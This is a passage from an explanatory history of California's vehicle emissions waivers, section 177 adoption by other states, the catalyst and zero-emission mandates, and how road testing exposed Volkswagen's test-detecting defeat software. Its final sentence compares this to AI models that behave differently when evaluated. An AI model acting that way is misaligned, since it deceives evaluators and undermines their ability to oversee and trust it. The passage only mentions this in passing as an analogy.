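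California's lawyers can usefully cite the case, but the court was reviewing a decision in the state's favour. It deferred to EPA, which had deferred to CARB. An EPA that wanted to refuse a waiver could ask for the same deference to its own reading of the statute. It would still have to base its refusal on one of the three findings, and the House report would weigh against it.

Two weeks earlier, the same court had partly overturned a waiver for California's limit of 1.0 gram of nitrogen oxides per mile on 1980 and 1981 models. Congress had ordered EPA to give small manufacturers two more years at a looser limit of 2.0 grams if they lacked the resources to meet a stricter one. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *American Motors Corporation v. Blum* (1979), the court held that California had to allow the extra time too, so the waiver could not cover companies such as American Motors.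 The 1.0-gram limit remained in place for large carmakers.

### The right to copy

For ten years after 1967, states other than California could not set their own emissions limits for new cars. By the mid-1970s, many states were struggling to meet federal air quality standards by their deadlines, and they asked Congress to let them adopt California's stricter limits. The House committee agreed that the ban "now interferes with legitimate policy powers of States", but it also thought Congress had been right in 1967 to worry about 50 different sets of rules.

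In 1977, Congress added Section 177 as a compromise that lets other states adopt California's standards. The 1990 amendments only added to the section, although the Congressional Research Service dates it to them. A state may adopt and enforce California's standards if EPA has approved its air quality plan, its standards are identical to ones for which California has a waiver, and both states adopt them at least two years before the model year begins. The House committee reasoned that this would not unduly burden carmakers, since they already had to build such cars for California.

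The committee described the provision that lets other states copy California as a grant of authority, and barred EPA from requiring any state to use it. A state that does use it doesn't need EPA's approval.

The requirement that a state's standards be "identical" to California's still left room for argument, because a state could copy every number and then add a rule that forced carmakers to change the car. If Minnesota adopted California's limits but also required cars to pass a test at minus 20 degrees that California did not use, a carmaker might have to redesign the catalyst for Minnesota alone. In 1990 Congress ruled this out. A section 177 state may not restrict the sale of a car that California has certified, and may not take any action that has "the effect of creating" a different car, which the statute calls a "third vehicle". A conference committee added the clause, which neither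 chamber's bill had contained and the committees that handled those bills had not discussed. The only official explanation is a remark in the conference report about the burden on manufacturers.

Together these provisions limit the number of standards for a new car to two. The ban reduces 51 possible rule-makers to one, and the waiver adds California as a second. Section 177 changes how much of the country each standard covers but doesn't add a third, and the third-vehicle clause prevents states from creating a third indirectly. EPA (2024), which granted a waiver for truck engines, described the result as "only two programs" for new vehicles.

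States that copy California can still have different rules under the cap. CARB's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Standards under Section 177* (2022) gives dates for Pennsylvania's adoption of the limits on smog-forming pollutants and greenhouse gases, but none for the zero-emission programme. Cars sold in Pennsylvania must meet California's exhaust limits, but carmakers have no quota of electric cars to fill there.

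Congress has sometimes denied other states the right to copy California's standards. In 1990 it set up a similar system for off-road engines, under which EPA "authorizes" California's standards instead of waiving the ban. It did not let California regulate locomotives or the smaller engines in farm and construction equipment. The Consolidated Appropriations Act of 2004 then barred other states from copying California's standards for spark-ignition engines below 50 horsepower, which power most lawnmowers.

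### A tighter nitrogen-oxide limit, step by step

Suppose CARB votes in early 2027 to halve its nitrogen-oxide limit for new cars, from 0.04 to 0.02 grams per mile, starting with model year 2032. The figures are invented, but a real rule would follow the same process.

EPA has no say in CARB's vote on a new limit. CARB follows its usual procedure and determines that its standards as a whole are at least as protective as the federal ones. It cannot enforce the new limit yet. A carmaker that thinks the limit unwise or the procedure unfair can challenge either one in California's courts, where the D.C. Circuit said such complaints belong.

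CARB then asks EPA for a waiver. EPA announces the request, holds a hearing and takes written comments, and may look into the following:

- Whether CARB had reasonable grounds for its finding on protection. A tighter limit on one pollutant, with nothing else changed, can hardly make the package weaker. If CARB had loosened its carbon monoxide limit at the same time, EPA could examine the trade, but it would need strong evidence to reject it.
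- Whether California needs its standards because of compelling and extraordinary conditions. For a pollutant that forms ozone in the Los Angeles basin, this is close to the case that Congress had in mind in 1967.
- Whether manufacturers can build such cars by 2032, given the cost. Most of the serious argument would be here, over test results, catalysts and the position of small producers.

EPA can only grant or refuse the waiver. It cannot rewrite the rule or consider whether 0.03 grams would have been a better limit, and it does not have to decide whether the limit is constitutional.

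The waiver process can be slow. CARB requested a waiver for its low-nitrogen-oxide truck rule on 31 January 2022, and EPA published its approval on 6 January 2025, although the rule was due to start with model year 2024. CARB amended the rule in the meantime, and EPA had to consider the amendments too.

If EPA approves California's 0.02-gram car limit in 2028, New York can adopt it. New York has used California's limits since model year 1993 and accounted for 6.1 percent of new light-duty sales in CARB's 2021 table, compared with 11.0 percent for California. It would have to adopt the limit through its own procedures at least two years before model year 2032 begins, which means some time in 2029 at the latest. It could not set a different limit, such as 0.03 or 0.01 grams.

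EPA's only question for New York is whether the state has an approved air quality plan, and that is decided in an earlier proceeding. New York does not have to show that its smog is extraordinary or that the limit is affordable. If it prefers to keep the federal standard, EPA cannot make it change. But if EPA took as long to decide on California's waiver request as it did on the truck rule, it would not decide until 2030. New York would then have had to either adopt the limit without knowing whether California would get its waiver or start with a later model year.

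### How many waivers, how many states

Published counts of California's waivers range from more than 50 to more than 100. *Transport policy* overviews tend to give the low figure. For example, the undated *US: Section 177 States* gives "over 50 waivers". EPA wrote of "dozens" in 2022. The Congressional Research Service reported more than 100 in 2025, and the State of California claimed more than 75 in June 2026.

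The counts differ partly because an old page misses recent decisions, but mostly because they include different things. EPA issues waivers for road vehicles and authorizations for off-road engines, and it also rules that some amendments fall "within the scope" of an earlier waiver and need no new one. The figure of more than 100 includes all three. California's figure of more than 75 includes waivers and authorizations, but probably not the within-the-scope rulings.

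The difference between a new waiver and a within-the-scope ruling can be small. When CARB extended the warranty requirements for heavy diesel vehicles, it asked EPA to treat the change as part of an existing waiver or, failing that, to grant a new one. EPA granted a new one, according to its *California State Motor Vehicle and Engine Pollution Control Standards*. Carmakers would have faced the same rule under either option, but a within-the-scope ruling would have left California with one fewer waiver.

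EPA has lifted the ban more than 75 times, by the best count for most purposes, and has issued more than 100 favourable rulings of all types. By the spring of 2025, it had refused only one request, in 2008, and withdrawn one waiver, in 2019.

The Congressional Research Service's list from that spring includes 17 states and the District of Columbia. In the northeast and mid-Atlantic, it lists Connecticut, Delaware, Maine, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania, Rhode Island, Vermont, Virginia and the District. The others are Colorado, Minnesota, Nevada, New Mexico, Oregon and Washington. Virginia's inclusion is open to dispute because people disagree about the legal status of some of its standards.

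Together with California, these states accounted for 39.7 percent of new light-duty registrations, a share often rounded up to "more than 40 percent." CARB's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the dealers' association data it uses leave out the District of Columbia, so the figure is slightly low. California alone has about 11 percent, so the states that copy it register well over twice as many new vehicles. The combined share includes every state that has adopted at least one of California's rules, so it overstates the reach of any single rule. Congress's attempts since 2025 to cancel several waivers have put some of those rules in doubt.

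### Whose power it was

The 1967 waiver restored a power California already had, though people often describe it as the source of the state's authority over car emissions. California wrote its exhaust limits under its own statutes when there was no federal limit, and other states could have done the same until 1967. Congress then took the power away from every state and required the federal government to return it to California, one set of standards at a time.

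The wording of section 209(b) fits this history. EPA waives "application of this section", meaning the ban in subsection (a). It does not issue California's standards or approve their content, and those standards would have been lawful without a waiver if Congress had never enacted the ban. The D.C. Circuit wrote that Congress meant the state "to continue and expand its pioneering efforts". Federal permission also shields the state's rules from the dormant Commerce Clause, but this too protects a power the state already had.

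If Congress repealed all of section 209, California would need no waiver, and Ohio and Texas could write their own standards, as states could between 1965 and 1967. If it repealed only the waiver provision, California would lose its standards for new cars and other states would have nothing new to copy. The Stop CARB Act, a House bill introduced in March 2025, would abolish the waiver and cancel existing ones while keeping the ban on state standards.

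## Catalytic converters, low-emission vehicles and the zero-emission mandate

Lawyers and engineers call an emissions limit "technology-forcing" when no car on the market can yet meet it. The National Research Council defines such limits as relying on devices that work in trials but are not yet widely sold. The regulator has to guess how fast the industry can bring those devices to market, and the companies that know most about this have a reason to understate the speed.

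CARB was slightly too pessimistic about gasoline cars in the 1990s and much too optimistic about electric ones. Congress had made the biggest bet earlier, in 1970. California deserves only part of the credit it often gets for introducing the catalytic converter.

### The 1975 deadline

At the end of 1970 Congress required 1975 models to emit at least 90 percent less hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide than the 1970 limits allowed. EPA translated this into limits of 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, compared with 3.0 and 28 grams for 1974 models. In *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus*, the appeals court's opinion on the deadline, Leventhal (1973) wrote that Congress knew the requirement was "drastic medicine". Congress therefore let EPA postpone the limits once, for one year, if carmakers had tried in good faith and could show that no effective technology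 would be available in time. It also told the National Academy of Sciences to study the question independently.

Carmakers had met earlier limits by adjusting the engine. To meet the 1975 limits, most would need a catalytic converter, a can in the exhaust pipe that holds a ceramic honeycomb or a bed of pellets thinly coated with platinum or a similar metal. Hot exhaust flows over the coating, where unburned hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. The metal speeds up the reaction without being used up. If the exhaust contains too little oxygen, a pump can add air.

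A catalyst does almost nothing until it is hot, so a modern car emits most of its pollution in the first minutes of a drive. When converters were introduced in 1975, refiners still added lead to most gasoline, and lead disables the catalyst. Those converters added oxygen to carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, but they did not treat nitrogen oxides, which need oxygen removed. Later "three-way" catalysts remove more than 95 percent of nitrogen oxides along with the other two pollutants, but only while the engine leaves almost no spare oxygen in the exhaust.

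Volvo applied for the one-year delay in March 1972, and International Harvester, Ford, Chrysler and General Motors soon followed. EPA's first administrator, William Ruckelshaus, refused them all in May. He had results from 500 test cars. One had met both limits, and none had covered the 50,000 miles that the law treated as a car's useful life. To estimate emissions at 50,000 miles, EPA's staff took a car's emissions at 4,000 miles, multiplied them by a factor for wear, raised the result because mass-produced cars do worse than prototypes, and lowered it because owners could replace the catalyst once. General Motors had tested no cars with the type of catalyst that EPA preferred, so the staff estimated how its cars without converters would perform with one.

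In February 1973 the court sent the decision back to EPA. Leventhal accepted that EPA could rely on a forecast, since Congress had not required the finished technology to exist two years ahead. But EPA had to show that its forecasting method was reliable, and he had serious doubts about the assumptions behind it.

Leventhal also compared the two possible mistakes. If EPA granted a delay that carmakers did not need, the country would get one more year of somewhat dirtier cars, which the National Academy thought would do little harm. If EPA refused a delay and one of the three big companies then missed the limit, nobody believed that the government would shut it down. EPA would probably loosen the limit at the last moment to whatever the slowest company could manage. Ford, which seemed to be ahead of General Motors on the best type of catalyst, would by then have tooled up for cars that cost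 more and drove worse than GM's. Leventhal thought that this would penalise the company that had done most to comply. His argument applies to any technology-forcing rule that regulators might relax late, and CARB faced the same problem in the 1990s.

### California as the place to start

On 11 April 1973 Ruckelshaus decided again whether to suspend the 1975 limits. The Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973) reprints his reasons. The technology had improved over the previous year. Of six General Motors cars that had completed 50,000 miles, three met the limits and two almost did. He judged that models making up 66 percent of sales would almost certainly pass certification.

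Manufacturing worried Ruckelshaus more. Neither the carmakers nor the catalyst suppliers had mass-produced catalytic converters, and the industry would need more than ten million in the first year. To keep to the schedule, carmakers had dropped their usual practice of trying a new part on some models first. Ruckelshaus wrote that he might have discounted the carmakers' warnings about stoppages, but Walker Manufacturing, which made catalyst components and stood to lose sales from a delay, gave the same warning "in the strongest terms".

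He postponed the national limits and required catalysts in California, which bought about a tenth of the country's new cars. Ford and General Motors had themselves proposed starting there. The limits he chose, in grams per mile, were these:

| Limit | Hydrocarbons | Carbon monoxide | Nitrogen oxides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal, 1974 models | 3.0 | 28.0 | 3.1 |
| California, 1974 models | 2.8 | 28.0 | 2.0 |
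| California's request for 1975 | 0.9 | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| EPA's decision for cars sold in California, 1975 | 0.9 | 9.0 | 2.0 |
| EPA's decision for other states, 1975 | 1.5 | 15.0 | 3.1 |
| Original federal limits for 1975 | 0.41 | 3.4 | 3.1 |

EPA overruled California on both carbon monoxide and nitrogen oxides. The state asked for a carbon monoxide limit of 17 grams per mile, but EPA refused the waiver and imposed a federal limit of 9 grams on cars shipped there, to make sure that carmakers would use catalysts. It also held California to 2.0 grams of nitrogen oxides instead of the 1.5 the state wanted. According to the National Research Council, EPA denied several requests in whole or in part between 1971 and 1975, so the common claim that it has refused California only once, in 2008, is true only of the decades after 1975.

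California offered EPA things it could not easily have found elsewhere. The state already had a system for enforcing separate standards, with assembly-line tests and a rule that 90 percent of production cars must meet the limit. Its big cities lie far from other states, so few residents could drive across a border to buy a dirtier car. Its own request had included the hydrocarbon limit of 0.9 grams, stricter than any limit in force. But Congress set the target and the deadline, and a federal official chose California as the trial market.

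### What the carmakers predicted, and what happened

Carmakers told EPA that 10 to 20 percent of catalysts would fail on the road, and Chrysler reported failure rates of up to 40 percent in tests. The companies feared ruinous recall and warranty costs. EPA found that many of the reported failures were physical damage that hardly affected how well the catalysts worked. When its staff compared five melted or cracked catalysts from Ford's tests with 14 undamaged ones, they found no statistically significant difference in performance. One Chrysler catalyst had melted extensively and still removed 70 percent of the hydrocarbons and 90 percent of the carbon monoxide. The National Academy estimated that the 1975 equipment would cost $160 more per car than the 1973 equipment, including $57 for the catalyst.

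Ruckelshaus had expected most models outside California to meet their looser limits without catalysts, but in 1975 President Ford told Congress that most new cars already had them. Carmakers had built the plants and ordered the parts to meet a federal deadline, and at the time of the 1973 decision they expected the full federal limits to apply to 1976 models. They had little reason to leave most of that capacity idle for a year, so the national spread of catalysts was not simply a case of carmakers choosing to extend a California rule.

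Catalysts also turned sulfur in gasoline into sulfuric acid mist, which EPA's new administrator, Russell Train, judged a potentially serious health hazard in 1975. President Ford had proposed national limits based loosely on California's that January. By June he wanted weaker ones, and the White House (1975) cited fuel economy and the newly recognised risk from the converter. Congress eventually kept its original targets for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide but delayed them to the 1980 and 1981 model years, respectively. The 1970 law therefore produced the technology roughly on Congress's schedule, but full compliance came five or six years late.

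### Four categories and one average

California took the lead again in 1990, when CARB adopted the low-emission vehicle programme, which applied from 1994 models. A 1988 state law had required the board to achieve the greatest possible reduction in vehicle emissions. According to the National Research Council, the programme treated the car and its fuel as one system. If carmakers planned to sell at least 20,000 vehicles that ran on a particular clean fuel, such as methanol or natural gas, CARB would require service stations to offer it.

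Earlier standards had set one limit for every car in a class. CARB now defined four categories, and a carmaker could certify each model in any of them. For passenger cars, the limits on organic gases (essentially hydrocarbons and related compounds) were 0.125 grams per mile for a transitional low-emission vehicle, 0.075 for a low-emission vehicle (LEV), 0.040 for an ultra-low-emission vehicle (ULEV) and zero for a zero-emission vehicle (ZEV). The sales-weighted average for all the cars a company sold in California had to stay below a figure that fell every year. It started at 0.250 grams in 1994, looser than any of the four categories, and reached 0.113 in 1999, 0.073 in 2000 and 0.062 in 2003.

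A company that sells 80 percent LEVs and 20 percent ULEVs has an average of 0.8 × 0.075 + 0.2 × 0.040, or 0.068 grams. That exactly meets the limit for 2002 but exceeds the limit for 2003. If the company replaces some LEVs with electric cars, so that it sells 70 percent LEVs, 20 percent ULEVs and 10 percent ZEVs, its average falls to 0.0605 and it passes. It could also pass without electric cars by raising its share of ULEVs to 38 percent, which gives 0.0617.

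This flexibility saved money because a company could start with the cars that were easiest to clean up and take longer with the harder ones. A company that beat the average earned credits, which it could sell to competitors or save for later years. Saved credits lost value over time.

By the same arithmetic, requiring electric cars on top of the average need not reduce organic gases from tailpipes at all, because a company that sold 10 percent ZEVs in 2003 could let its other cars average almost 0.069 grams instead of 0.062. In 1993 EPA said the requirement was not an emission standard, largely because it only restricted how carmakers met the average. EPA changed its mind a year later because electric cars also cut nitrogen oxides and fuel vapour, which the average did not count. Two federal appeals courts agreed that the requirement was a standard, so states that wanted to copy California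 had to follow the same rules for it as for any other.

### Costs that came in below the forecasts

Carmakers said in 1990 that they could not meet the LEV limits in the time available. CARB itself expected that they would need electrically heated catalysts to shorten the cold start, and thought that the ULEV limit might require fuels other than gasoline. Instead, engineers found coatings that survived higher temperatures, which let them mount the catalyst close to the engine, where it warms up quickly without a heater. Better gasoline and better electronic monitoring accounted for much of the remaining reduction in emissions. By the early 2000s, gasoline cars were cleaner than experts in either government or industry had thought possible in 1990.

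CARB had estimated an average cost of $170 a car above the federal standard. In 1994 the consultancy Sierra Research estimated it at $788, a figure the National Research Council uses as the carmakers' estimate. In 1996, after production had started, CARB calculated that the actual average was $120.

The last figure is CARB's own, so the agency was checking its own forecast. CARB had predicted that bringing a six-cylinder Toyota Camry up to the LEV limit would cost $137. It actually cost $79, largely because catalysts were cheaper than expected. A four-cylinder Honda Civic cost $76 instead of $86, but an eight-cylinder Ford Crown Victoria cost $152, against a forecast of $139. Even if CARB had undercounted the average by half, the true cost would have been $240, less than a third of Sierra's estimate.

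### How the limits reached other states

The 1990 Clean Air Act amendments set new national emissions limits and barred EPA from imposing the next set before the 2004 model year. States with smog could get cleaner cars sooner only by adopting California's limits under section 177. In October 1991 the 13 members of the Ozone Transport Commission, a body of northeastern governments that Congress had just created, pledged to do so. Massachusetts, New York and Maine had adopted California's limits by 1993.

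That autumn the carmakers offered to sell cars cleaner than the federal standard in the 49 other states if the northeastern states gave up California's programme, especially its electric car quota. After more than four years of negotiation, EPA completed the National Low Emission Vehicle agreement in early 1998. Cleaner cars arrived in the Northeast from 1999 and in the rest of the country from 2001. Massachusetts, New York, Maine and Vermont refused to join because they wanted to keep the electric car quota and California's limits for medium-sized trucks.

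EPA calculated that the agreement would reduce air pollution in the Northeast more than if every state there adopted California's programme. People move and drive across state lines, so a dirty car from Ohio also pollutes New York. The agreement would also take effect earlier than many states could have acted on their own.

The National Research Council concluded that the carmakers would have had no reason to sign without California's technology and the other states' right to copy its rules. Their willingness to spend money nationwide also suggests that selling two kinds of car was a burden, as they had always claimed. Even so, between 1994 and 1998 they sold LEVs in California and dirtier cars elsewhere, and they changed course only when a group of states threatened to extend California's rules to a larger area.

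The federal government followed with its own standards, Tier 2, for 2004 models. EPA copied the fleet average and the choice of categories, which it called bins, but based the average on nitrogen oxides. Because sulfur impairs catalysts, EPA also required refiners to cut the sulfur in gasoline, as California had done in the 1990s. EPA expected the rule to prevent about 4,300 early deaths a year by 2030, and valued the total benefits at $25 billion a year against costs of $5.3 billion.

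EPA relied partly on CARB's tests and cost estimates, but it also ran tests of its own. When CARB wrote its second round of limits in 1998, it fitted better catalysts to two sport utility vehicles, which exceeded the new limits in many of the tests. Its engineers believed that better fuel-control software would solve the problem, but CARB could not write that software and left it to manufacturers. It did not test heavier pickups, the vehicles whose limits carmakers objected to most strongly. EPA then retuned the engines and changed the catalysts on heavy trucks, and got their emissions below the Tier 2 limits. By 2004 both programmes had cut emissions from new cars by more than 95 percent, and some experts told the National Research Council that there was practically no difference between them.

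### The electric car quota

The 1990 programme also required ZEVs to make up at least 2 percent of each large carmaker's California sales of cars and light trucks in 1998, 5 percent in 2001 and 10 percent in 2003. CARB did not specify the technology, but it noted that only battery cars could qualify at the time. It argued that Los Angeles could not meet air quality standards in the long run without many ZEVs, and that there was "no assurance that ZEVs will be developed" unless the state required some sales.

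In 1990, CARB estimated that by 2000 an electric car would cost about $1,350 more than an ordinary one because of the battery. It raised that estimate to between $5,000 and $10,000 in 1994, and in 2000 its staff put the extra cost of a freeway-capable car at about $20,000, roughly fifteen times the original figure. Over the same period, CARB's estimate for gasoline cars was about 40 percent too high.

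Carmakers asked for changes at a review in 1994, and the board refused after a two-day hearing. For the next review it appointed a panel of independent battery experts. The panel reported in 1995 that advanced batteries would not be in commercial production before 2000 or 2001 even if everything went well, and that cars with ordinary lead-acid batteries would appeal only to a niche. In 1996 the board dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002.

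In return for the cancelled quotas, CARB got signed agreements from the seven carmakers that the rule covered. They agreed to put more than 1,800 electric cars with advanced batteries on California's roads as demonstrations. To make up for the pollution that the cancelled quotas would have prevented, they also promised to sell LEVs nationwide years before federal law could require it, and they kept that promise through the national agreement of 1998. The quota therefore helped to spread LEVs even though carmakers could not meet it, because CARB and the northeastern states could both offer relief from it in exchange for cleaner gasoline cars.

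CARB kept the 2003 quota but weakened it in stages. From 1998 a carmaker could meet up to 60 percent of its quota with very clean gasoline cars, each counting as 0.2 to 1.0 of an electric car. The quota was 10 percent of sales, so if these gasoline cars earned the lowest credit, they would have had to make up 30 percent of the company's sales to reach that limit. A second battery panel reported in 2000 that the best candidate, a nickel-metal hydride battery, would cost $9,500 to $13,000 in the required quantities and carry a car only 70 to 100 miles. The board voted unanimously that September to keep the quota. Four months later it let carmakers fill another 20 percent of the quota with vehicles such as gasoline-electric hybrids, which CARB had refused to count in 1990.

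In June 2002 a federal judge blocked the rule while he considered a lawsuit from carmakers and dealers, who argued that federal fuel economy standards preempted it. CARB settled the following year. Large carmakers could now satisfy much of the rule by together building about 250 fuel-cell cars, which make electricity from hydrogen, by 2008. The number would rise to 2,500 for 2009–2011, 25,000 for 2012–2014 and 50,000 for 2015–2017. CARB also let a fuel-cell car in any state that had copied the rule count in all of them, so that carmakers would not have to build separate cars for each state.

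CARB's staff wrote in 2004 that there did not appear to be "a viable path" to a general market for battery cars, and that they fully expected fuel cells to reach commercial sale. Carmakers agreed, and had spent several billion dollars on fuel cells.

### The verdict of 2006 and what came after

The National Research Council concluded that CARB's electric car quota was a misjudgment that had damaged the agency's credibility. General Motors had spent an estimated $1 billion on electric cars, compared with a total research budget of about $6.5 billion in 2004. The committee's main explanation was that the quota required a particular technology, whereas carmakers had a good record of meeting limits that let them choose the method. CARB's wrong guess about heated catalysts did not matter because carmakers could use something else, but they had no substitute for the battery.

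The committee saw some benefits. A study credited the quota with new jobs in California and advances in batteries for other uses. CARB commissioned that study, so it deserves some scepticism, but the independent battery panel of 2000 also found that the research had "undoubtedly" helped to improve batteries for hybrids. The committee declined to say how much California had contributed to the development of hybrids, which would have required knowing the companies' own strategies.

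CARB was too optimistic about batteries in 1990 and too pessimistic in 2004. Nissan's Leaf went on sale in late 2010 and Tesla's Model S in 2012, and by 2023 plug-in cars made up about a quarter of new car sales in California. Both models used lithium-ion cells, not the nickel-metal hydride batteries that the 2000 panel had thought most promising. Fuel-cell cars have remained rare. CARB later returned to battery cars, with a rule that would have required every new car to be zero-emission by 2035.

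Electric cars succeeded partly for reasons that had little to do with CARB. Makers of laptops and phones paid for much of the early improvement in lithium-ion cells, and governments in the United States, Europe and China subsidised buyers or producers. The quota's most direct contribution was probably its credit market. Tesla sold only electric cars, so it earned far more credits than it needed and sold the surplus to established carmakers that fell short. This income helped Tesla survive when it was young and made little profit, but that does not show whether electric cars would have arrived without the quota, or how much later.

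### When to revise a standard

Both battery panels gave CARB information that the carmakers could not credibly provide. The companies had told the board in 1994 that the cars would not be ready, and it had kept the rule. When independent experts reached a similar conclusion in 1995, it changed the rule more than a year before the first deadline. Ruckelshaus had given weight to the catalyst suppliers in 1973 for the same reason, and Congress had required the National Academy's study by law. The panels could only advise, though, and in September 2000 the board voted for a schedule that its own experts had just called unworkable.

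Reviews every two years let CARB correct its mistakes, but they also had a drawback that Leventhal would have recognised. If companies expect a rule to weaken, those that delay investment do better than those that prepare. In October 2000, CARB's staff complained that the reviews and the changes that followed had "interfered with the orderly growth" of the electric car market because nobody could plan. The gasoline limits went through the same reviews without that trouble, since from 1994 the reviews dealt mostly with the quota.

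The National Research Council nevertheless recommended that both CARB and EPA keep reviewing their most important standards. Its account also suggests that a review works best when it is scheduled well before companies have to commit to tooling. The 1996 change met that condition, and CARB received promises in exchange. The January 2001 change came only two years before the 2003 quota, and CARB received nothing comparable.

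Keeping the experiment in one state also limited the potential damage. A failed 2 percent quota in California would have affected about 0.2 percent of national sales. Northeastern states increased the risk by copying the quota, and carmakers went to court over whether batteries designed for California would work properly in northeastern winters.

### Heavy diesel engines, where EPA led

For trucks and buses, by contrast, EPA acted first. It adopted limits in 1997 for 2004 engines, and California adopted the same ones two years later. In 2001 EPA cut the soot limit for 2007 engines to a tenth of its previous level and phased in a similarly deep cut in nitrogen oxides by 2010. The filters and catalysts needed to meet these limits would not work with ordinary diesel, so EPA also lowered the permitted sulfur in the fuel from 500 parts per million to 15.

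California adopted almost identical limits. Its staff paper took the cost estimates from EPA's analysis and drew on EPA's account of the technology, according to the National Research Council. The committee reasoned that most heavy trucks travel between states, and many of those on California's roads are registered elsewhere, so the state gains more from a strict national rule than from its own. A truck that fills its tank in Nevada also needs clean fuel there, which California cannot require.

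EPA forced technology here much as CARB had with cars, but with fewer reversals. In reviews published in 2002 and 2004, it found the engine makers on schedule and kept the deadlines. It also refused petitions from truckers and an engine maker to reconsider.

Nine other states, including Georgia and North Carolina, adopted California's 2007 truck limits even though these matched EPA's, because they worried that industry pressure would lead EPA to weaken or delay its own. Adopting a California rule can therefore protect a state against later federal changes, even if the rule is no stricter than the federal one at the time.

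EPA set the first emission limits for outboard motors and personal watercraft in 1996. Two years later, California adopted the limit EPA had planned for 2006 but applied it from 2001, with a further cut to 35 percent of that level by 2008. New York copied the California rule for watercraft. The committee's finding that California usually led on cars and EPA on heavy diesels therefore describes which agency acted first, and the other agency sometimes set stricter limits. The finding also covers only the years up to 2006. California has since moved ahead on trucks as well, with the low-nitrogen-oxide rule that EPA approved in December 2024.

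## How California's laboratory helped expose Volkswagen

CARB and EPA approve cars using a test with a public driving schedule. From model year 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that recognised the schedule and ran the emission controls fully only during the test. Both agencies approved these cars year after year. University researchers measured the excess pollution in 2013, and CARB then spent more than a year working through Volkswagen's explanations before the company admitted using the software.

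### The road tests of 2013

European researchers had found that diesel cars on the road emitted, on average, four to seven times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a non-profit research group, wanted to know how diesels sold in the United States performed. Engineers at West Virginia University proposed a budget of about $194,000 and received about $69,000, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

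Diesel exhaust contains too much oxygen for a three-way catalyst to remove nitrogen oxides (NOx), so diesel cars need other equipment. A lean NOx trap stores the gases on a coated surface until the engine burns extra fuel to clear it. Selective catalytic reduction converts the gases to nitrogen and water by spraying a urea solution into the exhaust, and the solution has to be refilled.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the engineers' tests of three cars. Cars A and B had the same 2.0-litre engine, but A had a trap and B had a urea system. Car C was a heavier four-wheel-drive vehicle with a 3.0-litre engine and a urea system. Two came from rental agencies and one from a private owner, and none showed a fault code. The report did not name the makes, but the university later identified A and B as Volkswagens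 in *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015).

Each car carried a portable analyser made by Horiba, which drew gas from the exhaust pipe and measured its composition while a meter recorded the flow. The engineers used these readings to calculate the mass of each pollutant, then divided it by the distance driven. They used five routes in California and also drove car B from Los Angeles to Seattle and back, a round trip of nearly 4,000 kilometres. The limit for nitrogen oxides was 0.07 grams per mile. The table gives average emissions as multiples of that limit.

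| Test | Car A (trap) | Car B (urea) | Car C (urea) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, Los Angeles area | 14 | 8 | 1.1 |
| City streets, Los Angeles | 23 | 19 | 1.6 |
| Mountain road, Mount Baldy | 35 | 16 | 9.5 |
| City streets, San Diego | 34 | 16 | not tested |
| City streets, San Francisco | not tested | 19 | 1.2 |
| Federal test on rollers, El Monte | 0.5 | 0.4 | not tested |

The Los Angeles city route follows, with small changes, the streets on which engineers originally based the federal test. Cars A and B emitted about 20 times the limit on that route, but stayed well under it in the official test, which simulates a similar trip on rollers. On the long drive north, car B averaged about six times the limit, though it met the limit on some flat stretches at a steady speed.

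### What the El Monte laboratory added

CARB let the researchers run cars A and B at its El Monte laboratory, where both passed the federal test easily. Car B also did well on EPA's supplemental test for hard acceleration, which, like the federal test, follows a published schedule.

The engineers also used the laboratory to check the portable analyser, measuring car B's exhaust on the rollers with it and with CARB's own equipment at the same time. The portable unit's nitrogen oxide readings were lower by about 19 percent on the federal test and 5 percent on the European one. An error of that size could not explain emissions 20 times the limit.

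Other innocent explanations were also weak. With the equipment and two people on board, cars A and B weighed only about 10 percent more than in the official test. Hills and traffic raised emissions, but car C's emissions were close to the limit on the same city streets. The engineers also started every road test with a warm engine, which should have produced lower emissions than the official test's cold start.

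Thompson and colleagues did not accuse anyone of cheating. They suggested that car B's catalyst might be too small, or that its maker might have cut the urea dose so that owners could go longer between refills. They took the clean laboratory results as further evidence that both cars were working as intended. They warned that three cars were too few to support conclusions about diesels in general.

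### How the software recognised the test

Much of what is known about the software comes from facts Volkswagen admitted in the Justice Department's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement* of January 2017. Engineers began designing the 2.0-litre engine for the American market in about 2006. Supervisors concluded that it could not meet the new nitrogen-oxide limit and still attract enough buyers, so they approved software with two modes. The car met the limit in "dyno" mode, named after the dynamometer, but on the road it used a mode that cut pollution much less.

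The federal emissions test follows a fixed schedule of speeds, so an engine computer that records speed and time can detect whether a trip matches it. According to the notice of violation EPA sent in September 2015, Volkswagen's software detected tests using vehicle speed, engine running time, air pressure and steering wheel position.

Volkswagen added the steering-wheel check later, after parts began to fail in customers' cars in 2012. Engineers suspected that some cars were staying in dyno mode on the road, which put more stress on the exhaust system than it could bear for long. They changed the software so that a car started in road mode and switched to dyno mode only when it detected a test. To make detection more reliable, they had the software check the steering angle, since the wheel isn't turned during a test on rollers. A senior supervisor approved the change in about April 2013.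 Volkswagen put it into new cars and later into cars already on the road, and told regulators that the update was an improvement.

US law calls any part or program that senses driving conditions and adjusts the emission controls accordingly an "auxiliary emission control device". Carmakers may use these devices but must describe and justify each one when they apply for certification. A device is an illegal defeat device if it weakens the controls in normal driving and no exception applies. The main exceptions cover starting the engine, protecting the car from damage or accident, and conditions that the official test already largely includes. A program that weakened the controls to save an overheating engine could therefore be legal. Volkswagen's switch provided no protection that a properly designed exhaust system would have needed. Volkswagen used it to exploit the difference between the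 test and ordinary driving. Evaluators of AI models face a similar problem when a model behaves differently under testing.

### CARB's investigation, 2014–2015

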